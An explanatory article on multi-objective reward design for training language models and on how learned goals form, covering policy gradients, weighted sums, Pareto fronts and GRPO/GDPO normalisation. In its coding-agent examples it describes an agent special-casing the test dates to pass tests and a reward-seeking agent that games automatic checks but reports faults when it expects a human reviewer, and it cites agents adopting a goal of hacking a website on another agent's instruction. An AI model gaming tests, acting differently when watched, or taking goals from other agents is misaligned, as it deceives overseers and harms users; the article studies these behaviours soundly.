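# Multi-objective reward design in AI training and how learned goals form

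## Reward signals, trained policies and what counts as a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It is now one of the last stages in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning for qualities that are easier to score than to demonstrate. Few developers score only one quality. For a coding assistant, they may add points for code that works and for code that reads well, and subtract points for rambling. The choice of scores shapes how the finished system behaves. It also bears on the harder question of what the system has come to aim at, if anything.

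### The training loop

The trained system is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. A grader, which can be a program, another network or a person, gives the output a numerical score called a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop behind ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

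The update has a compact mathematical form, the policy gradient, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use to compare most current training methods. In its simplest version, for whole answers:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a task from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ produced for it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most raise the probability of $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ multiplies that direction, so a large reward makes the step long, a reward of zero cancels it, and a negative reward reverses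 it. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many tasks and answers, which gives the direction in which the average reward $J$ rises fastest.

If every reward is positive, this rule pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, with a stronger push for better answers. Trainers therefore usually subtract a baseline from the reward. The result, called the advantage, is how much better an answer scored than the baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimated update much less noisy but leaves its average direction unchanged. An answer's probability can rise only if others fall, so equal pushes on all answers cancel out. Some methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the baseline. Others use the average score of several attempts at the same task, and often rescale the advantage by how much those scores vary.

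In the formula, $r$ multiplies a change to the weights. It is not an input to the policy, and the policy need not register it at all. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes this point by correcting the common comparison of reinforcement learning to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Ringer instead imagines asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, which produces obedient dogs without any dog ever eating a biscuit. This analogy correctly places the reward outside the animal, but it is also slightly misleading, because training alters one network in small steps and does not choose among finished ones.

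The coding model described in KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the separation. During training, a critic receives the final pass or fail result, the test outcomes and later turns of the session, while the acting model receives only the record of its work so far. The developers discard the critic once training ends. An agent can run tests itself and read the results, but those results are then part of its input, like any other text, and are distinct from the reward that later adjusts its weights.

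The multiplier's effect also depends on the network it acts on, so a list of rewards doesn't fully describe what training will produce. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of open language models partway through their original training and applied reinforcement learning to each. Two snapshots that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, under the same reward for correct answers. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and gave rewards at random. One snapshot still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in the best of 32 runs, provided the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have drawn on abilities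 the model already had.

### Where the rewards come from

The most direct source of reward for code is an automatic test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a program of about twenty lines that saves the candidate code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Math problems with known answers can also be checked automatically. These checks are easy to run, but they can be wrong. The KwaiKAT Team at first blamed the learning algorithm for what turned out to be faults in the testing setup. Roughly 16% of early training attempts contained a failure of the test environment, and one class of bug corrupted the verdict on 6–7% of samples.

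Many qualities have no such test, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgments, and use its score as a reward signal. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that people will prefer one answer to the other. If one answer scores a full point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

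Written rubrics are a newer source of reward. *RubricHub* (2026) recounts that developers adopted them for open-ended tasks with no single correct answer. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges a response against each criterion, and the training program combines the judgments into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the judge. OpenAI has also used rewards from users, training ChatGPT on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

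Other signals mainly restrain the policy. A length penalty subtracts points for long answers. A drift penalty subtracts points when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the model did before reinforcement learning began, which discourages strange outputs that happen to score well. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) combines a drift penalty with unit tests and an automatic check of code style. In the KwaiKAT reward scheme, tests carry the highest weight, and a fix earns full marks only if it removes the bug and breaks nothing else. The scheme also penalizes repeated text and malformed commands, gives some credit for failed attempts that found the right files, and uses a judge model to look for lapses such as skipping the relevant tests after a fix. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends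 basing the reward on running the code wherever possible and keeping preference scores for secondary aims.

### A coding agent with three rewards

As a simplified example, suppose developers are training a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In one task, the agent must repair a program that misreads dates. It can read the task's ten tests in the project folder. The grader produces three reward signals: the fraction of tests passed, a quality score between 0 and 1 from a reward model, and a length penalty of one point per thousand tokens. The agent makes three attempts.

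| Answer | What the agent wrote | Tests passed | Quality score | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A thorough repair that handles every date format, in 800 tokens | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| B | Special cases for exactly the dates in the ten tests, in 200 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | An elegant repair that mishandles leap years, in 500 tokens | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

With the test signal alone, the three attempts average 0.9, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.1 and C has −0.2. The update makes A and B more likely by the same multiplier, although B will fail on the first date that the tests left out. It makes C less likely, although C is closer to a real solution than B. The other two signals change these advantages by an amount that depends on how the developers combine the signals.

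### Four things people call "the goal"

There are at least four reasonable answers to the question of what this agent's goal is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made most of the distinctions between them, and a lot of later work on AI safety has kept its terms.

The intended goal is what the designers want, which here is a program that reads its users' dates correctly. This goal exists in the designers' heads and perhaps in a document.

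The reward function is the rule that turns outputs into numbers. Textbooks on reinforcement learning often equate it with the agent's goal. This follows the reward hypothesis, which Abel and Ho (2026) discuss in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, that having a goal amounts to maximising accumulated reward. They point out that the numbers mean nothing by themselves. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies the same, so a reward has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. Some kinds of reward function also cannot express certain preferences. Suppose an agent edits two files in turn, and its designers would accept tabs in both or spaces in both but no mixture. A grader that scores each file separately cannot express this preference, because the combined score of the two consistent policies always equals that of the two mixed ones, so the consistent policies cannot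 both score higher than both mixed ones. A grader that scores the files together can express it. Abel and Ho cite a general theorem that in any finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function based only on the current state can express.

A third sense is the goal that best predicts the system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic account in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), using the example of a chess computer too complex for anyone to predict by tracing its circuits or program. An opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational for a player that wants to win. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that using it requires no view on whether the machine really has desires. An obvious objection is that the stance applies to everything, since even a lectern behaves exactly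 as if it wanted to stay where it is. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he replied that attributing this desire to the lectern predicts nothing we did not already know, whereas with people, animals and computers the stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a different objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a single run is consistent with all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness cannot be objective, because they capture only how well a chosen model fits a system. Dennett's position offers a partial answer, since how well a description predicts is a fact, whoever chose the description. The objection still matters in practice, because several goals can fit the same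 observations equally well and only new situations can distinguish them.

The fourth sense is a goal represented inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues use a strict definition, on which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Abel and Ho use a looser idea, a representation that combines with knowledge about the world to steer behaviour. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. A rat acting from habit keeps running to the old spot, so if the rat stops going there, that counts as evidence of a goal.

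### Thermostat, chess program, coding agent

An engineer builds a thermostat to keep a room comfortable. It has no reward function, because nobody trained it, but "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour very well. Inside, it has a set point and a switch, with no search among alternatives. Little in it is specific to heat, and as Dennett observed, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that talk of goals is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism covers, as when an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one simple mechanism covers everything it does.

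A traditional chess program searches several moves ahead and picks the line whose final position scores highest on an evaluation formula, which might give points for pieces and for a well-defended king. This objective is written in the code, and it is different from winning. Moves that score well usually also help the program win, but a program that looks six moves ahead may take a pawn and allow a checkmate on move eight. An opponent who predicts that the program will play to win is right until that happens. If the developers tuned the formula by reinforcement learning, with one point for each victory, the reward function is distinct from both the formula and the opponent's prediction. And if they meant the program as a tutor, they intended it to give a beginner an enjoyable game.

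The first two senses are easy to state for the coding agent, but the last two are not. "It tries to fix the bug" and "it tries to make the tests pass" predict the same behaviour on most tasks but differ on answers like B. Nobody wrote an internal goal into the weights, and no labelled line of code reveals one. The agent might represent an objective and plan towards it, or it might rely on many habits that happen to produce good code. After training, the reward function affects the agent's choices only through its earlier effect on the weights.

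An agent also gets some of its goals from its instructions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which calls for precise definitions of goal and belief that researchers could use for measurement, cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. In such a case, part of what training produces is a readiness to adopt goals from certain sources, which is distinct from any particular goal.

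### Ends and means

A goal in the internal sense is a motivation, meaning a disposition to choose actions believed to lead to a given result. The term makes no claim about consciousness. Motivations form chains. People usually want money for the sake of something else, but someone who wants to avoid pain needs no further reason, and in Dennett's account, naming a basic desire like this ends the series of "why?" questions. Wanting something as an end means wanting it for its own sake, while wanting it as a means depends on its leading to something else and should stop when it no longer does.

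Suppose one of the ten date tests is wrong and requires the program to accept 30 February. An agent that wants to pass tests for their own sake will make the program accept the date. An agent that wants to pass tests only as a means to a working program will leave the date invalid and report the faulty test. A third agent might want to pass tests as a means to a high score. It will make the program accept the date if it expects an automatic check, but may report the fault if it expects a careful human reviewer. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere use the term reward-seeking for behaviour guided in this way by beliefs about what the grader rewards, and whether training tends to produce it is in dispute. On the many tasks where every test is correct, all three agents could hand in the same code and receive the same reward.

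## Adding several rewards into one number

The policy gradient multiplies each update by a single number, but the coding agent's grader produces three. Written side by side, an answer's scores form a vector reward, such as (1.0, 0.6, −0.8) for the thorough repair A. Developers usually turn the vector into one number with a weighted sum. They choose a fixed weight for each signal, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results:

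$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

The weights can decide which attempt training favours. These are the totals for the three date repairs under three sets of weights, listed in the order tests, quality, length:

| Answer | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 0.5 | Weights 1, 0.7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the thorough repair | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.34 |
| B, special cases for the ten tests | 1.30 | 1.90 | 1.33 |
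| C, elegant but wrong on leap years | 1.10 | 2.25 | 1.28 |

Each column has a different winner. Equal weights favour B, which works only on the dates in the tests, even though they may look neutral. The totals in that column average about 1.07, so B's advantage is +0.23 and A's is −0.27, and the update makes A, the thorough repair, less likely. A comes first only if the weight on tests exceeds the other two combined and the weight on quality is more than six times the weight on length.

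### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no weights. Under the standard definition, given in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), one policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The same test works for single answers. C dominates any attempt that scores (0.7, 0.8, −0.6), because it ties on tests and does better on quality and length. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. A, B and C are all on the front of this set, so choosing among them takes a judgement about which objectives matter more.

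A weighted sum makes that judgement by setting how much a unit of each reward is worth relative to the others. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals. If the weights are the market prices per kilo, the weighted sum is the mine's revenue. Because the weighted sum of several averages equals the average of the weighted sums, developers can combine the signals before training and then use any ordinary algorithm.

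### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose developers score agents from 0 to 10 on correctness and on readability, and must choose among three fixed policies. The Correct policy writes code that works but nobody can follow, and averages (10, 0). The Readable policy writes clear code that fails, and averages (0, 10). The Balanced policy is mediocre at both, and averages (4, 4). Neither Correct nor Readable dominates Balanced, since each scores 0 on a measure where Balanced scores 4.

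However, no weights select Balanced. If correctness has weight $w$ and readability has weight $1-w$, Correct totals $10w$, Readable totals $10(1-w)$, and Balanced totals 4. One of the two weights must be at least a half, so either Correct or Readable always totals at least 5. Someone could still reasonably prefer Balanced. In a similar example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine's owner prefers a site with modest amounts of two minerals because it partly satisfies two groups of customers, although no prices would make it the most profitable site.

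On a graph, Balanced lies in a dent below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) repeats the familiar complaint that weighted sums miss policies in such dents. But if the developers toss a coin before each task and use Correct for heads and Readable for tails, the average is (5, 5), which is higher on both rewards than Balanced's (4, 4). Balanced is then no longer on the Pareto front, so a method loses nothing by never selecting it.

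In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove that if random policies are allowed, the policies that maximise some weighted sum with all weights positive are exactly those on the Pareto front. The complaint that weighted sums can miss some of these policies therefore applies only when every policy must be deterministic. Luo and Pappas (2026) describe the geometry behind this in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, the achievable long-run averages form a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and each edge to mixtures of two policies that differ in a single situation.

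There can be good reasons to exclude policies that choose at random. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that no town would accept a dam controller with some chance of emptying the reservoir. But a language model normally samples its words, so its policy is already random. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can also alternate between the options instead of choosing at random. With these numbers, alternating dominates Balanced as long as each step's reward counts for more than two-thirds as much as the previous step's.

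With random policies, the problem is instead that no weights single out the coin toss between Correct and Readable. With equal weights, Correct, Readable and every mixture of the two total exactly 5, so training could end at any of them. With a weight of 0.51 on correctness, Correct scores highest. Qiu and colleagues therefore favour the Chebyshev rule, which takes each objective's shortfall from its best achievable score, multiplies it by a weight, and minimises the largest result. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 points for Correct or Readable, 6 for Balanced and 5 for the coin toss, so the rule selects the coin toss. Other weights select other mixtures. But when Shah and Jeewa tried the rule and the weighted sum on small test problems, including a game in which a submarine trades treasure against time, both methods favoured certain regions of the front.

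### Balance on average and balance in each run

The coin toss averages (5, 5), but no single run ever scores (5, 5). Half the users get working code they can't read, and the other half get readable code that doesn't work. Whether this counts as balance depends on when the developers apply their measure of success, $u$, to the vector of scores $\mathbf{r}$:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r})\big]$$

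The expression on the left averages the scores over many runs and then applies $u$ to the averages. The one on the right applies $u$ to the scores from each run and then averages the results. Suppose $u$ is the lower of the two scores. Balanced gets 4 under both expressions. The coin toss beats it on the left with 5, but gets 0 on the right because its lower score is 0 in every run. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two expressions always give the same result.

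Hayes and colleagues use a daily commute to illustrate the difference between caring about the average outcome and caring about each one. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, and only the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well. A patient who will have a treatment only once also cares about the single outcome, as do most people who ask a coding agent for a repair.

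A grader that scores finished answers can easily reward balance within each answer by using the lower of the two scores as the reward. Correct, Readable and the coin toss then earn 0, while Balanced earns 4. This is still an ordinary reward, with one number per answer, but it selects Balanced, which no fixed weights could do. Developers can also make one score count only when another is high enough. Balance across answers is harder to reward because the grader scores one answer at a time.

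### The Skalse–Abate theorem

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define an objective as any rule that ranks all policies using only $J_1, \dots, J_k$, where $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of reward $i$ under policy $\pi$. An ordinary reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. They prove that an ordinary reward can rank all policies in the same order as an objective only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

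Under an ordinary reward, tossing a coin to choose between two policies is worth the average of their separate values, so if Correct and Readable tie, the coin toss must tie with them. But an objective defined as the lower of the two average scores gives Correct and Readable 0 each and the coin toss 5, and no ordinary reward can reproduce that ranking.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four natural objectives, and find that ordinary rewards can express them only in degenerate cases:

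| Objective | Version for the coding agent | When an ordinary reward suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Prefer the higher average on tests, and compare length only if those averages tie | The rewards always agree, always oppose each other, or never vary |
| Best worst score | Raise the lower of the averages for tests and quality | One reward's average is the lowest under every policy |
| Thresholds | Meet as many targets as possible, such as 90% on tests and 0.7 on quality | No target separates some policies from others |
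| Constraint | Maximise quality while averaging at least 90% on tests | The two rewards rank policies alike, or the limit makes no difference |

A very large weight only approximates strict priority. Suppose the developers multiply the test score by 1,000. A policy that passes 0.01% more of the tests gains 0.1 points, but if its answers are 600 tokens longer, it loses 0.6 points and ranks lower, whereas strict priority would rank it higher. With a larger weight, only smaller differences in test score can be outweighed this way, but the problem remains because policies' average scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Developers may not mind, because few would want answers 600 tokens longer for so small an improvement. Failing to enforce a constraint can matter more. A constraint can require a policy to pass at least 90% of the tests, whereas a fixed weight lets enough extra quality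 compensate for any number of failed tests. Methods for enforcing constraints therefore adjust the weight during training.

Skalse and Abate note that their theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and the group's, follow expected utility. He also assumed that if two gambles have the same expected utility for every person, they have the same expected utility for the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, objectives replace people and possible runs replace outcomes. The extension took some work because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every gamble over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles over them.

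The theorem requires a reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. The result is far weaker if only the best policy has to match. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some ordinary reward makes it the best. For example, the grader can give one point whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and nothing otherwise. Skalse and Abate consider this version of the problem trivial. They argue that training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well. Developers would also need to know the best policy already to write such a reward. The approach also fails when the best policy is to choose between two options by coin toss, because any ordinary reward that makes the toss optimal makes each option optimal on its own.

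### Whether one number can express any goal

These results bear on an older dispute over the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It equates having a goal with maximising accumulated reward, where the reward is a single number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a related but bolder proposal, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They argued that a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as cautious or risk-seeking attitudes, and that methods for several objectives solve special cases.

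Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that a single reward could produce learning, imitation and the basic use of language, but object that many goals involve conflicts that one number can't capture. They cite the policies that weighted sums miss, though this argument is much weaker once random policies are allowed. They also cite strict priority, and there the objection holds. Finally, they argue that vector methods, not scalar ones, are more general, because a single reward is a vector with one entry.

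Their biological argument is less convincing. An animal has separate drives for food, water, safety and company, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single signal couldn't combine hunger, which an animal can put off for hours or days, with pain, which needs an immediate response. But a fixed formula can combine many drives, and it can weight them differently as circumstances change if the state includes those circumstances, such as the time since the last meal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also rejects the reward hypothesis, but not because of this biological argument.

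Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent trained only on the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that must balance journey times against pollution, while the price of pollution permits changes daily. Planners who keep the objectives separate can work out a set of policies in advance and choose among them each morning. This is a good reason to record signals separately, but it doesn't show that one number can't express the planners' goal on a given day.

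In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues asked exactly which goals satisfy Sutton's claim. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles among them, and prove that a step-by-step reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one higher or treats them as equal.
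2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third option into A and B, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

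The value $u$ of a history then has a simple form:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the next step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor from the fifth axiom. Completeness already excludes some goals, such as one that treats justice and mercy as impossible to compare. Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that real people violate the axioms all the time. They reply that a person's goal is separate from how the person behaves in pursuing it.

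Strict priority violates continuity. Suppose a coding agent can finish a job quickly, finish it slowly, or delete the customer's database. Continuity requires that, for some small chance of deletion, gambling on the quick job is exactly as good as doing the slow one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study the opposite assumption, which they call "Safety First", under which any chance of the disaster, however small, is worse than every safe option. No single reward can express this preference. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, vectors of numbers compared in strict order of priority can still represent the preferences. The drawback is that lower priorities matter only when the higher ones tie exactly, so an agent that put safety first would take a year over the job to reduce the risk of deletion by one in a billion.

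Constraints on averages violate independence. Suppose developers want the highest quality they can get with an average of at most 500 tokens per answer. They prefer a fair answer of 400 tokens to an excellent one of 800, which breaks the limit. Mixing each half and half with a brief reply of 100 tokens gives averages of 250 and 450. Both are within the limit, so the developers now prefer the mixture with the excellent answer. Adding the same reply to both options has reversed their preference. Bowling and colleagues infer that such objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal, whereas *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* treats the same violation as a refutation of the reward hypothesis. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a coherent goal must satisfy independence. The critics have a point, because a firm with a fixed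 monthly computing budget can provide long answers only when others are short, and that preference is coherent. A limit on each individual answer avoids this problem, since the grader can score any answer over 500 tokens as a failure.

The fifth axiom is about memory. Wanting the agent to use tabs in both files or spaces in both violates it, because the first choice determines which second choice is better. Bowling and colleagues trace such examples to this axiom and note that adding the earlier choice to the state can fix them. Caution about risk causes a similar problem. Someone might prefer a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5, and whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can't express the standard mathematical forms of risk aversion across all possible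 runs. A reward based on the whole history can, so the claim in *Reward is enough* about cautious attitudes holds only for such rewards. The coding agent's grader reads the complete session before scoring it, so only the first four axioms restrict what its developers can express.

Another kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. For example, developers might want the coding agent to always be able to restore the original files. Skalse and Abate show that in any one environment, an ordinary reward can express such a requirement, for instance by penalising every state from which the files can't be restored. No single ordinary reward can express it in every environment, so the developers would have to identify those states again for each new project.

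## Why a reward's real influence differs from its weight

A weight sets what one more unit of a reward is worth. But the trainer subtracts a baseline before updating the policy, so training depends on differences between sampled answers. Suppose the coding agent corrects the leap-year fault in C, so that all three date repairs pass all ten tests. Every answer now scores 1.0 on tests, so each one's difference from the average is zero. With equal weights on the three signals, A's advantage is −0.37, B's is +0.13 and the corrected C's is +0.23. Multiplying the test weight by 1,000 leaves those numbers unchanged. Only quality and length still affect the update, and together they make the thorough repair less likely and the special cases for ten dates more likely.

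### Variation and correlation

Before any rescaling, the advantage of answer $j$ is a sum with one term for each signal $i$:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij} - \bar r_i)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the answer's score on the signal and $\bar r_i$ is the average score across the attempts. The typical size of a term is the weight times the signal's standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around their average. If test scores run only from 0.98 to 1.00 while length penalties run from −0.8 to −0.2, the length penalties have thirty times the range. Developers would need a weight about thirty times larger on tests to give the two equal influence.

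Signals can also reinforce or cancel each other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely each signal tracks the final advantage. Their result simplifies to:

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_j}{\sigma}$$

In this formula $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of signal $i$ after weighting, $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between signals $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. For the original three repairs, with C still wrong on leap years, equal weights give these values:

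| Signal | Standard deviation | Correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Quality score | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Length penalty | 0.30 | 0.99 |

In this group, equal weights act as little more than a length penalty, partly because length varies most and partly because the test and quality scores almost cancel. C has the worst test score and the best quality score, so the two have a correlation of −0.97. The numbers would be different for another task, and developers couldn't see any of this from their list of weights.

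Positively correlated reward signals count for more than their weights suggest. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on seven signals, including valid syntax (weighted 0.05), compiling (0.05), running without errors (0.25) and passing every test (0.60). A program must earn each of these four before it can earn the next. A program that passes every test therefore earns 0.95 more from these signals than one with a syntax error, although the weight on passing is 0.60.

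### Dividing by the spread

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

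Dividing by the standard deviation puts every task on a similar scale, but it can also cancel the effect of a weight. Suppose the three repairs tie on tests and quality and differ only in length. Their length penalties are −0.8, −0.2 and −0.5, which become advantages of −1, +1 and 0. If the developers cut the length weight to a thousandth of its value, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink a thousandfold, so the advantages don't change.

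*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this effect in agents learning household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task, and a small reward whenever their prediction of what they would observe next became more accurate. The prediction rewards could total at most 0.1 points per attempt. But early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed, so they tied on the 10-point reward, and the division scaled the small differences in prediction reward up to full size. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same magnitude, and in all three runs the agents finished with a success rate of 1% or less. Their predictions had become almost perfect because they had settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did as well as those trained without the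 prediction reward.

The division also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a task, which is a reason to distrust updates from groups whose scores barely differ. Leaving the rewards undivided can instead slow learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that learning is very slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers similar scores, however accurate the model is. A less accurate reward model can lead to faster learning if it spreads the scores further apart.

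### The collapse that GDPO was built to fix

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes another loss of information. In its example, two answers are each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better answer has then earned both rewards.

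Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward $k$ separately and only then adds the results:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of tasks, which stops them from growing as developers add rewards. Before that step, the two methods compare as follows:

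| Total scores | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same separate normalisation four months earlier, after a translation experiment went wrong. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Ichihara and colleagues attribute this to readability scores varying more than accuracy scores. A separate judge model preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.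 With separate normalisation, the trained model's translations were preferred 69% of the time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a plain sum gives the same total to an answer that earns only the first reward and one that earns only the second. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, often distinguishes such answers in larger groups, but not always. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second, and state that GDPO yields non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages are actually zero, because the two rewards are exact opposites in that group and their normalised scores cancel.

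GDPO also fails on the three original date repairs. With equal weights, it gives A −0.74, B +0.78 and C −0.03, so the thorough repair (A) still ranks last and the special cases (B) first. Length still has a correlation above 0.99 with the advantage, because tests and quality still oppose and cancel each other after normalisation.

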